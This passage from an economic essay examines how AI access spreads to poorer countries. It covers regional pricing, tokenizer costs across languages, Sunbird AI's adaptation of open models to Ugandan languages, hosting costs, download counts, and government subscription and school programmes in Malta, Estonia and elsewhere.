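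India's users bring in little money so far. In the second quarter of 2025, ChatGPT earned $9 million from in-app purchases there, just over 1% of its $773 million worldwide. A year later, the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) reported that Indians accounted for 20% of AI app downloads. It estimated that foreign companies earned ₹10 billion from AI in India and had 100 million users there, which comes to ₹100 each, or a little over a dollar. If that is a year's income, it is close to the $1.46 that ten simple questions a day would cost over the year. A basic chatbot for Indians may therefore be close to covering its costs, and companies are planning packages at $2 to $5 to make up the difference.

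India is also an unusually attractive market. It has so many internet users that Google launched some AI search features there earlier than in many other countries. A country with 5 million people and the same average income could not expect three companies to compete for its users with free subscriptions. It might still benefit if a regional phone company extended an offer to the other countries it serves. Airtel, for example, is also the second-largest mobile operator in Africa.

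### Different prices in different countries

As of January 2025, individuals paid the same price for the leading AI subscriptions wherever they lived. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, which Dennis and colleagues calculate was at least 20% of average income in low-income countries. They noted that Netflix, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business already varied their prices by location. ChatGPT Go and the planned $2 to $5 packages have since moved the AI industry towards regional pricing, though mostly by selling poorer customers a more limited plan instead of the same one for less.

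A company can profit from charging less in a poor country. Suppose two countries each have 10 million possible subscribers, and serving each subscriber costs $2 a month. In the rich country, the service is worth $30 a month to 4 million people and $20 to the other 6 million. In the poor country, it is worth $8 to 4 million and $5 to the other 6 million. If the company must charge the same price in both countries, it earns most at $20, and nobody in the poor country subscribes. If it can set a different price in each, it earns most by charging $20 in the rich country and $5 in the poor one.

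| Per month | One price: $20 | Two prices: $20 and $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers in the rich country | 10 million | 10 million |
| Subscribers in the poor country | 0 | 10 million |
| Gain to rich-country users, after paying | $40 million | $40 million |
| Gain to poor-country users, after paying | 0 | $12 million |
| Company's profit on these sales | $180 million | $210 million |

Nobody loses in this case, and the company gets more of the extra value than its new customers do. This result depends on the poor country having been priced out before. If the poor country had 100 million possible subscribers in the same proportions, the most profitable single price would be $5. Allowing two prices would then raise the rich country's bill by $150 million, all of it extra profit, and users in the poor country would gain nothing. The old worldwide price of $20 suggests that the real market was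 closer to the first case.

Prices can differ only so far between countries, because people in rich countries can use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, to buy at the poor country's price. In the example, if 2 million of the rich country's 10 million subscribers did so, the company would lose $30 million, which is all it gained by having two prices. Selling through a local phone contract makes it harder to buy from abroad, which is another advantage of the Indian bundles.

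The cost of computing sets a firmer limit. A streaming company can sell a film for very little in Ethiopia because one more viewer costs it almost nothing. An AI agent that works for hours uses a lot of computing power, which costs the company just as much when the customer is poor. If serving each subscriber in the example cost $10 instead of $2, the company would still sell at $20 in the rich country but couldn't sell profitably in the poor one. Pricing by country can therefore spread chatbots much further than agents, unless agents become cheaper to run. This matters because agents are the fastest-growing use of AI and may become the most valuable.

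### What companies leave out

The best models usually reach paying customers first. In January 2025, people needed a $20 subscription to use o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model. Free plans improve as costs fall, and competition from open-weight models pushes companies to improve them sooner, so part of free users' disadvantage is that they get better models later. But free plans still limit use after their models catch up, and these limits matter most to people who want to use AI for work.

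Language affects both the quality of the service and its cost. Models learn mainly from text on the internet, which is plentiful in English and scarce in most African languages. They also split text into tokens, and Petrov and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Users who pay by the token therefore pay more for the same sentence in some languages, and those on free plans may reach their limit sooner.

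Companies can reduce this cost when they want to. With its GPT-4o model, OpenAI cut a sample sentence in Hindi from 90 tokens to 31, and the English version from 27 to 24, according to its announcement, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024). The Hindi sentence had cost more than three times as much as the English one and now cost about 30% more. But Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, and companies have much less reason to make this effort for smaller languages.

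AI services seem to gain users when their models get better at local languages. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that adoption sped up in Asia in the first quarter of the year, most of all in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, and attributes this partly to improvements in how models handle Asian languages. The explanation is plausible, but new features, marketing or government campaigns could have had the same effect. A better test would compare adoption among speakers of different languages in the same country, where models had improved in some of those languages but not others. Companies also have good commercial reasons to improve their products for rich countries like South Korea and Japan, so the finding is weak evidence that the market will do as much for Hausa or Quechua.

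People who can afford a service may still have no way to pay for it. Many people in poor countries have no bank card, and a foreign company may not accept the payment systems they do have. Even a free trial that renews automatically can exclude them, because the company needs a way to charge them later. DeepSeek avoided this by not asking for a card. Phone companies can also help, since many of their customers already pay them in small amounts.

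Some AI services aren't available at any price. Companies keep some models off the market everywhere for security reasons, and American companies don't offer their services in China, Russia, Cuba or Belarus because of sanctions, local restrictions or their own policies. DeepSeek's large market shares in those four countries show that a rival can fill much of the gap. People there can still use AI, but they have less choice and depend more on one company and the government that regulates it.

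Other needs have too few paying customers, even where everyone has access. Suppose a language has a million speakers, and a tenth of them use AI and bring in a dollar a year each, as Indian users seem to. The resulting $100,000 a year would hardly pay for a small team to collect recordings, test medical answers and correct mistakes. This is less of a problem for general-purpose models than for earlier software, because a company may improve its model's performance in a small language without trying to. But somebody still has to check whether the advice is right, and a company has little reason to do so for so little revenue.

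### Is deliberate sharing redundant?

If markets spread AI widely and quickly, efforts to share its benefits might duplicate what companies would have done anyway. Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously. They cite falling prices and the spread of downloadable models, and point out that most people will never need to develop an AI system to benefit from one. Their main doubt at the time was about cost, but the objection has since grown stronger, because the price of a given level of ability has kept falling and companies have given away subscriptions to people who could not have afforded them.

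Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets will be enough, partly because many places lack the infrastructure, though they don't object to markets as such. They also argue that the duty to share covers how AI is designed as well as who can use it, so developers should build new applications with people markets have served badly.

Most of the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South comes from people who have no connection or lack basic digital skills. Among people who were online and had those skills in early 2026, those in the North were only 1.23 times as likely to use AI as those in the South. If cheaper plans, better language ability and easier payment removed this difference entirely, the South's overall rate would rise from 15.4% to only about 19%, still well below the North's 27.5%. AI companies don't usually lay cables or teach people to read. But phone companies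 do extend their networks for profit, so some of the remaining gap may close without public money, though more slowly than the price of AI is falling.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that the possible gains from AI are so large that partnerships with governments and international bodies could achieve more than markets alone. This is less convincing as it stands, since almost any effort could achieve more with help. Whether these partnerships are worth paying for depends on what the money would otherwise fund and how long people would have to wait for the market to provide the same benefits. A 14-month delay in getting a better homework helper may not justify a large programme, but the same delay for a tool that prevents deaths in childbirth might.

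A free commercial service also differs from an entitlement because the company can change or withdraw it. Perplexity owed its Airtel users nothing once their free year ended, and OpenAI could add advertisements to a plan people had already signed up for. Strong competition limits such changes, but a country with only one willing supplier has little protection if that supplier raises its prices or leaves.

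The objection is therefore much stronger in some places than in others. A public subsidy for ordinary chatbot subscriptions in Mumbai would mostly pay for something companies already give away or sell for a few dollars. In rural Chad, few people are online and no company expects to earn much from them, so a cheaper subscription would change very little. Spending there on electricity, connections and tools in local languages would duplicate almost nothing that companies already provide.

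## What changes when models and research are published openly?

Unlike the owner of a free service, a company that publishes a model's weights can't change or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Those people can run the model for as long as they have a computer that can hold it, and most licences also let them alter it and sell what they build with it. But they have to find the computer and somebody who knows how to use it.

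### Degrees of openness

Companies share their work in several ways, and a developer in a poorer country can do quite different things with each.

| What the company offers | What the developer can do | What the developer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A research paper | Learn a method and try it on a smaller scale | Compute, data and any details the paper leaves out |
| An API to a closed model | Build a product at once, without owning hardware | Money for every request, and the company's continuing permission |
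| Weights | Run, adapt, compress and keep the model | Hardware and skill |
| Weights, training data and code | Also check what went into the model, or rebuild it | For rebuilding, compute on the scale of the original training |

A company can give access to a model through an API without publishing anything. Munga (2026) points out in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that the provider of a closed model decides how far its customers can adapt it. Developers who download a model's weights can decide this themselves. 张 (2026) reports in *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, that some African developers compare using American models to renting a house and using Chinese open models to owning one. Like homeowners, developers who run their own models also have to pay for maintenance.

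A licence can restrict what people do with a model's weights, but most large Chinese releases have permissive licences. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, tracked 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that 81% of them used one of two standard licences that permit commercial use, and that none limited users to non-commercial purposes.

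Full openness is rarer. The American institute Ai2 publishes the code of its OLMo models and information about their training data, so that others can study how it built them. Longpre and colleagues' *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. This decline matters to people who adapt models. For example, someone who wants a model to work in Acholi, a language of northern Uganda, would like to know how much Acholi is in its training data.

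### From a download to a working service

Uganda has about 40 languages, while ChatGPT officially supported 59 worldwide in 2025. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, adapted an open model to the country's languages. Farmers now use the adapted model to get weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 of these languages, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026).

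To choose a base model, Sunbird first tried models from Meta and Google, as well as Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. allAfrica reports that Qwen understood the local languages better. The published scores are less clear. Before any adaptation, Qwen did better than Google's Gemma on one standard measure of translation and worse on another, and both did poorly.

Sunbird then had to find text in languages that hardly appear online. It scanned out-of-print books, collected dictionaries and proverbs, and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station. It found Bible translations in 28 languages, some in archaic wording. After cleaning the text, it had about 750 million characters, perhaps 1,500 novels' worth.

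Training on this text took about 8 hours on eight H200 chips for the 32-billion-parameter version of Sunflower, and 6 hours on four chips for the 14-billion-parameter version. If a chip costs $5 an hour to rent, those runs would have cost $320 and $120. These figures leave out trial runs, salaries and the collection of the text, which must have cost far more. Sunbird then fine-tuned the models on about 3,000 examples of requests and good answers. It also trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, to make them less likely to invent facts or repeat one phrase endlessly. The Hewlett Foundation and Canada's IDRC supported the work financially.

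The adaptation roughly doubled the average translation score, to 0.40 for the 32-billion-parameter model against 0.19 for Qwen without the extra training. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely strings of letters match those in a professional's translation. Translating into English, the model scored 0.435, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.408) and GPT-4o (0.354). Sunflower came first in 24 of 31 languages. Sunbird designed the test, but professional translators wrote the reference versions.

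Sunflower did much worse on general knowledge. On multiple-choice questions in Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Luganda, it got 41.7% right, compared with 28.2% for the unadapted Qwen and 64.8% for GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then. Guessing would give about 25%. A farmer with a sick cow needs a system that can both understand the question and answer it correctly, and a few hours of extra training mostly improved the understanding.

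The next step is to compress the model. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 32 billion parameters fill 64 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Rounding each number to 4 bits reduces that to 16 GB, with some loss of accuracy. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Speech-Ultravox-32B*, the page for a version that accepts spoken questions, lists requirements of about 80 GB for the full model and 20 GB for the compressed one, including working memory. The full model needs a data-centre chip, but the compressed one could fit on an expensive gaming card. Volunteers do much of the compression for popular models. Alibaba's team published only 54 of the 28,531 Qwen conversions in one common format for home computers, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a Hugging Face report.

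Finally, somebody has to host the model by keeping a computer running to answer requests, unless the model is small enough to run on the user's phone. Munga says that Sunbird used Gemma for newer work because its small models need less computing power, fit on phones and can learn speech as well as text, which helps people who can't read. The preview version, Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, has 5 billion parameters and covers 69 African languages, though not equally well. When it transcribes speech, its errors amount to 16% of the words in Swahili and 50% in Luganda. Sunbird also lists a Sunflower built on the newer Qwen3.5. Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* describes a Swahili version of Gemma from another African developer, with 1 billion parameters, that runs on the device itself. Its users don't need a connection for each question, which would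 matter in places like rural Chad.

An adapted model can also inherit slants from its base. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, asked Sunflower politically sensitive questions in Luganda, three times each. Sunflower described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics and gave mostly positive answers about Chinese business in Uganda. It also defended the high salaries of Ugandan members of parliament, which Qwen readily described as controversial. This defense therefore probably came from the Ugandan training. Uganda's government is Sunbird's partner and launched Sunflower in October 2025, but a handful of questions isn't enough to tell whether anyone intended this result, and the radio and news text could also have produced it.

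### Paying per use or running a server

A developer can pay for a closed model per use, pay another company per use for an open model, or run an open model on a rented server. In June 2026, a million tokens of output cost about $3.40 from the Chinese open model Kimi, $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These prices come from 华侨网's *“训练速度快且成本低”，非洲开发者集体转向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Foreign Policy*.

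Suppose that an answer takes 400 tokens. Suppose also that a server with one 80 GB chip costs $2 an hour, or $1,440 a month, and can handle 50,000 answers a day, allowing for busy hours. Part of an engineer's time costs another $1,560 a month, however many servers there are. (The server and salary figures are assumptions, and the example ignores the smaller charge for reading the question.)

| Answers a day | Closed model at $25 | Open model at $3.40 | Own servers |
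|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $300 a month | $41 a month | $3,000 a month |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | $408 | $3,000 |
| 50,000 | $15,000 | $2,040 | $3,000 |
| 150,000 | $45,000 | $6,120 | $5,880 |

The server breaks even with the closed model at 10,000 answers a day. Breaking even with a company that hosts an open model takes about 144,000 answers a day, on three servers, because the company serves many customers at once and so keeps its chips busier. A small developer will therefore often pay least by using an open model on another company's server.

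The comparison also favors open models, because the open model is small enough to run on one chip and the closed one is expensive. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheaper closed model, cost 18 cents per million tokens in early 2025. At that price, 50,000 answers a day would cost $108 a month, and the server would never pay for itself.

Developers may also run models themselves because they don't want to send medical or legal records abroad, or because no closed model handles their language well. And a host that offers standard Qwen doesn't necessarily offer a Ugandan version of it. According to the page for Sunflower's speech version, no commercial provider on Hugging Face runs it, so anyone who wants to use it has to arrange a server.

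The savings from open models are hard to verify. In Kenya, Sentai Simons used about a million legal files to adapt a Chinese open model and build JibuDocs, which turns paper records into a searchable database. He told Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) that this cost about $25,000, and that a service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million. At $25 per million tokens, $1 million buys 40,000 tokens of output per file, about the length of a short book, which is a lot for a search tool unless his estimate covers years of use. The saving was probably still large, but the forty-fold figure is a founder's guess, and Xinhua, as China's state news agency, had an interest in repeating it.

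### What the download counts can show

Nobody knows how many people use open models, because most of the copies run on private machines. Researchers count downloads instead.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models. Qwen alone had 942 million, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so a company whose automatic tests fetch the same model every night adds one each time.

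*Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user, per model, per day. Among models created in the last year of that period, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. Hugging Face (2026) puts China's share much higher, at 41% over the past year. The difference is probably due in part to how the two sources attribute downloads. The earlier study assigns more than half of the downloads to individuals and online groups with no clear country, many of which repackage companies' models.

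The figures for Qwen vary even more, as do those for its derivatives, the models that people have made by adapting or compressing it.

| Who counted | When | Downloads | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | March 2026 | 942 million since late 2023, on Hugging Face | No total given |
| Hugging Face | March 2026 | No total given | 113,000, or over 200,000 with every model that carries a Qwen tag |
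| Hugging Face | August 2026 | 2.045 billion in 2026 alone | 151,448 |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | Over 3 billion on all platforms | Over 300,000 |

Alibaba's totals ought to be higher because they include downloads from other websites, such as China's ModelScope. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, writes that the 3 billion came in six months, while the article carried by CCPIT gives it as a cumulative total. The cumulative reading fits better because Lambert and Brand's figure and Hugging Face's figure for 2026 add up to just under 3 billion, even with January and February counted twice. For derivatives, Hugging Face's count of 151,448 is safer because it covers a single public site. Constellation Research, citing the Hugging Face report, says the number grew by roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026.

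Most downloads of open models are of small ones. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of language model downloads. Across models of every kind, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to The AI Wire. One small model, which turns sentences into numbers so that software can search them, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. Small models are downloaded more because they are cheap to run, but also because automatic systems fetch them constantly and there are many more of them to choose from. When Hugging Face compared leading models of each size, those with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as those with more than 100 billion.

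These totals sort models by where their makers are based, so they don't measure how much people in poorer countries gain. The evidence for that comes mostly from individual cases. 张 reports that thousands of African developers took up Chinese models within a year. That is a tiny number compared with billions of downloads, but one developer may serve many people. The Gemma version of Sunflower had 426 downloads in a month, according to a copy of its Hugging Face page, and any one of those could in principle supply a service for a whole district. AI Singapore adapted Gemma into a version of SEA-LION, its model for South-East Asian languages, and the company GoTo built an Indonesian model on that version to run the voice assistant in its payment and transport apps. Google's *Beyond English* says that this lets millions of Indonesians use the apps in their own languages. Google made Gemma, so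 it isn't a neutral source, but the download count would miss nearly all of those people.

### How far behind are open models, and do they lower prices?

The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, citing figures from Mozilla, describes them as approaching closed models' performance.

The gap is wider for a small organisation, because the strongest open models tend to be very large. In 2026 the largest Chinese release of each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, CCPIT reports. Even at 4 bits each, 2.78 trillion parameters fill 1,390 GB, which takes at least 18 chips with 80 GB of memory. At $2 an hour for each chip, that comes to about $26,000 a month, however little the model is used. Sunbird works with models of 5 to 32 billion parameters. To use the strongest open model, it would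 have to pay a host and so depend on a supplier again, though it could choose between several.

Open models should also lower prices. Any company with enough chips can sell access to a published model, so hosts compete until the price is close to the cost of running it. In the June 2026 figures, the two closed models cost seven to nine times as much as Kimi.

Customers do seem to be choosing open models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among more than 400 models, Chinese open models accounted for about half of all use in mid-2026, up from less than a quarter a year before, according to a *New York Times* analysis that 张 cites. But OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* warns that the marketplace's figures over-represent models that are hard to get elsewhere.

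Anthropic and OpenAI could still charge $25 and $30, so competition hadn't brought the price of leading models down to that of open models. Some customers evidently find the extra ability worth paying for. The pressure on prices is probably greatest for older and weaker closed models, which have close open substitutes. It is uncertain how much of the general fall in AI prices is due to open competition, because better chips and training methods would have lowered prices anyway.

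### Why no AI system is yet a certified public good

Published weights are a public good in the economist's sense, but international organisations reserve the term "digital public good" for open software, data, standards or content that meets safeguards such as privacy and helps to achieve the United Nations' development goals. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies these products, partly so that governments can find and reuse them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* reports that the alliance had recognised no AI systems by July 2026.

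The standard developed around software, which can be shared mostly by publishing its code. An AI system also depends on its training data and weights, and the standard's requirements can conflict. Developers who train a model on patients' records can't both publish the data and protect the patients' privacy. Officials of the Asian Development Bank, who wrote a foreword to the study, add that full openness could make misuse easier.

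The study distinguishes an open licence, which anyone can read, from real access, which takes data, computing power and expertise. It recommends a strategy for giving public-interest projects access to compute, including for running models. It also recommends treating training data in local languages as public infrastructure and investing in local people who can test the systems. Sunbird's experience with Sunflower suggests that these are the right priorities, because it got the base model for free but had to raise money for the text, staff and machines. Sunbird managed without a certificate, so the lack of one is a weak measure of whether open models are useful. But a health ministry without AI specialists would rely more on outside judgement about which models are safe to adopt.

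### Published research

A published method may be useful to people who will never run the author's model. Sunbird relied on published work at almost every stage. It transcribed the radio programmes with an adapted version of Whisper, a speech model that OpenAI had released, and used a translation model from Meta to create extra text in the smaller languages. American companies therefore contributed to Sunflower even though its base model was Chinese.

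Sunbird fine-tuned the models cheaply with a published technique called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If one layer of a model is a table of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers, it holds 25 million numbers. At the setting Sunbird chose, LoRA trains two strips of 5,000 by 16 numbers and multiplies them together to get the correction. That is 160,000 numbers to train, or 0.64% of the full table, so fine-tuning needs much less memory.

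Leading laboratories now publish selectively. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing competition and safety. DeepSeek, by contrast, described the training of its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in 2025. Large companies still publish many papers, and most of those that Hugging Face's users rate highest come from big organisations in China and the United States. But these papers may omit the details that competitors would most like to know.

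Secrecy does more harm to followers with little computing power. A rival with 10,000 chips can often rediscover an unpublished method by trying many variations, but a university with eight chips can't. Techniques that save computing power are most useful to groups like the university, while a full recipe for training a frontier model would be of little direct use to it because it could never afford to follow it.

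### Why companies publish, and why they stop

Many companies that publish weights make their money from something else. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Rai notes that it distributes Qwen through its cloud to business customers in markets including South-East Asia and Africa. Developers who learn to use Qwen may then pay Alibaba for the computing power to run it. The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 models in the first part of 2026, which The AI Wire says they use to demonstrate their hardware. Newer laboratories have less to sell besides the model. theCUBE Research suggests that some of them publish large models to establish technical credibility and attract paying API customers.

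These motives can fade. A company may stop releasing open models once it is well known, when other hosts take the customers it hoped to win, or when its best model becomes valuable enough to sell by itself. Its government may also object. A leader can also lose its position quickly without formally deciding to stop. Meta's Llama had 37.4% of open-model use on OpenRouter in January 2025 but had dropped out of the monthly top ten by August, after the disappointing reception of Llama 4. Meta released few open models over the following year, then published new ones in the summer of 2026. Baidu, by contrast, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025.

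Losing access to a closed service hurts a country more than a company's decision to stop publishing the open models it relies on. In the summer of 2026 the United States briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and foreign customers could do nothing about it. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, Sunflower would still work as well as before, and would fall behind only gradually as better models appeared elsewhere.

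Switching to another company's model is also fairly cheap once a developer has the right text. Sunbird has already moved between Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, and the final training run for its largest 2025 model would have cost only a few hundred dollars at the rental price assumed above. The scanned books, the radio transcripts and the people who know how to use them are all in Uganda and are much harder to replace. Munga likewise sees the use of Gemma as a sign that African developers choose whatever suits their needs and have no particular loyalty to China.

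African developers can only choose among models that somebody else has decided to publish. allAfrica's article concludes that Chinese open models don't end Africa's technological dependence. The download figures support this conclusion, since almost all widely used base models come from the United States, China and Europe. If companies there all kept their next generation of models private, African developers could keep improving the models they have, but they would have to pay for anything better or train it themselves.

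## What can governments provide to their own citizens?

Governments can pay for AI that companies and independent developers would not supply on their own. The cost and reach of this support depend on its form.

| What the state does | Where the money goes | Who gains directly |
|---|---|---|
| Buys subscriptions | A fee for each user, every year | People with a device, a connection and a reason to sign up |
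| Uses AI in public services | Clean records, trained staff, software and checks | Anyone the service already reaches |
| Builds models or data centres | A large sum at the start, then electricity and staff | Developers and researchers, until somebody turns their work into a service |

AI in public services can reach people who never use a chatbot. A farmer who gets a better weather warning does not need an account and may not know that AI was involved. But software that improves a service does not help where the service is missing, as in a clinic with no nurse or a village that gets no warnings.

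### Malta's free subscriptions

On May 16, 2026, the government of Malta and OpenAI announced a free year of ChatGPT Plus for every citizen and resident who completed a national course on AI. According to Thian's *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*, people log in with their national digital identity and take an online course of about two hours in Maltese or English. They then choose between ChatGPT Plus and a Microsoft package that includes the Copilot assistant. The University of Malta and a state agency, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, designed the course, and the agency distributes the subscriptions. Anyone aged 14 or over can take part.

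The economy minister, Silvio Schembri, has twice given parliament figures for the scheme. The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026) reports his July answer, and Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports his November answer.

| | After seven weeks | Early November 2026 |
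|---|---|---|
| Signed up | Over 29,000 | About 50,000 |
| Finished the course | 15,839 | About 32,000 |
| Finished, of those who signed up | 55% | 64% |
| Finished, of 574,000 residents | 2.8% | 5.6% |

Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* puts the number of eligible people at 574,000. That figure appears to cover the whole population, including young children who can't take part. If an eighth of residents are under 14, excluding them gives a take-up rate of about 6.4%. Citizens living abroad can also apply, and counting them would lower the rate.

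The number of people finishing the course has also fallen, from about 2,260 a week in the first seven weeks to fewer than 1,000 a week after that. At the later pace, it would take about five more years for half of Malta's residents to finish.

ChatGPT Plus costs $240 a year, so two hours of study earned the equivalent of $120 an hour. Few people who wanted the subscription would turn that down. Some who didn't take up the offer may not have heard of it, or may have found the course off-putting, but many were probably content with the free version of ChatGPT. More than 91% of students surveyed by Malta's further and higher education authority already used AI every week, according to Illum's *Aktar minn 91% tal-istudenti jużaw l-intelliġenza artifiċjali kull ġimgħa*. The scheme offered them a better plan and some instruction, but they already had access to AI. The course could matter more to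 an older person who had never tried a chatbot, but the minister's figures don't show how many of the 32,000 were in that position.

They also don't show what Malta paid. Darren Carabott, an opposition member of parliament, asked for the contract in October. Schembri refused to publish it, saying it contained commercially sensitive information, but offered to let Carabott read it in confidence. The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that subscriptions for the whole population would cost roughly $130 million at the retail price. The subscriptions people actually took up were worth at most about $7.7 million at that price, or $13 per resident. Malta has probably paid less than that if it pays for each user and got a discount. If it agreed a fixed fee for the whole country, it may have paid much more than $240 for each person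 who took up the offer.

Indians got similar subscriptions without any public money. Malta is too small for companies to compete over it in that way, so a government deal may have been the only way to get such an offer. Still, the Indian giveaways give Malta reason to expect a very low price. If a tenth of the 32,000 kept ChatGPT Plus after the free year, they would bring OpenAI about $770,000 a year, which is trivial for a company of its size. The deal is worth more to OpenAI as a model for larger countries. George Osborne, who runs its programme for governments, said in OpenAI's announcement (2026) that he hoped others would follow.

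The earliest subscriptions run out in May 2027, and Emerging Europe notes that the government had not said who would pay after that. If the state stops paying, people must pay $240 a year themselves or use the free version, which was already available. The article also quotes the French AI researcher Pierre-Carl Langlais, who compares the offer to the free credits that cloud companies use to lock in customers. Being able to choose Microsoft's Copilot reduces the risk of lock-in only a little, since Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. A course that taught general skills and let people pick from several unrelated suppliers would leave Malta freer to change its policy later.

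### Buying for schools

Estonia's AI Leap programme serves a narrower group. It began in September 2025 with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. The state and private companies fund it jointly, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, and its backers include founders of Skype and Wise. Estonia worked with both OpenAI and Google on versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that respond to students with questions instead of answers, according to ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*.

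Schools can choose whether to join. Laura Kalda, the programme's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that 99% of upper secondary schools had joined in the first year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. Student use was much lower. The learning app opened to all students in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated their accounts and just under half of those used the app each week, according to a case study by Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants. That is 38% of the 20,000 students with an account, and about 19% using it weekly.

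The app had been open for only about two months at the time of these figures, and some students may have preferred an ordinary chatbot that does the homework. The figures show how far use can lag behind access, even in a small, rich and well-connected country. Estonia is still extending the programme. AI Leap planned to add 38,000 students in 2026, and Eurydice, the EU's education information network, reported in November that the programme was expanding across general and vocational schools. Primary schools must wait for a study of the effects on younger children.

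Greece began with a trial in 20 secondary schools, selected from different regions and social backgrounds. It planned to give ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education, to teachers from December 2025 and to students from March 2026 (Greek Reporter, *Greece Launches “AI in Schools” Program to Bring ChatGPT Edu Into Classrooms*, 2025). The government said it would expand the programme nationwide only if the pilot succeeded (iefimerida, *Greece Partners with OpenAI to Bring AI Tools to Public Schools*). Starting with a pilot delays any benefit to everyone else, but it lets the state learn from the results before paying for a national programme.

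Some less wealthy countries have moved faster. OpenAI reports that 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan completed training for ChatGPT Edu, and that 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. That averages 34 prompts per user, or one or two every working day, which is modest but suggests more than curiosity. In Jordan, over a million students and 100,000 teachers have "engaged" a national assistant called Siraj, though that could include students who opened it only once. Both sets of figures come from the supplier, and neither includes a price.

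### AI inside public services

Governments can also use AI where citizens won't see it. In Kenya, the judiciary used an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 court cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, according to the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Brazil, a system called VICTOR turns scanned court documents into searchable text. It cut the time to check whether a case could go to the Supreme Federal Court from 40 minutes to five seconds. The Indian state of Telangana used AI to give farmers weather forecasts.

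Singapore's tax authority has an assistant that lets people check what they owe and change their payment plans. The World Bank reports that it saved taxpayers nearly 12,000 hours in 2024, which averages only about seven seconds for each of the country's roughly 6 million residents. People with a complicated tax problem may have saved an afternoon, so the tool could still be worth having, but its main value is probably the staff time it frees. Malta is attempting something broader. The Malta Independent's *New servizz.gov portal aims to make government services simpler, more personal* (2026) describes a new AI-powered portal that organises government services around people's lives instead of around departments.

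The software is often a small part of the work. An agency that keeps its records on paper, or in several systems that can't exchange data, has to put them in order before an algorithm can use them. In a World Bank survey, governments named data quality and availability as a leading obstacle to using AI in their back offices. For services that deal with the public, poorer countries pointed to missing skills, poor connections and a lack of tools in local languages. The work continues after the launch, because staff leave, rules change and models become less accurate as conditions diverge from their training data. The World Bank therefore advises governments to fund AI as a running cost, and where possible to pay suppliers for results.

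A mistake in a public service is also harder to escape than a bad answer from a chatbot. In a test in Bangladesh, an AI method that used mobile phone data to find poor households for cash payments was less accurate than traditional methods. If such a system wrongly passed over a family, they could not switch to another government. They would need a person to appeal to, and somebody in the ministry who could tell when the system was wrong.

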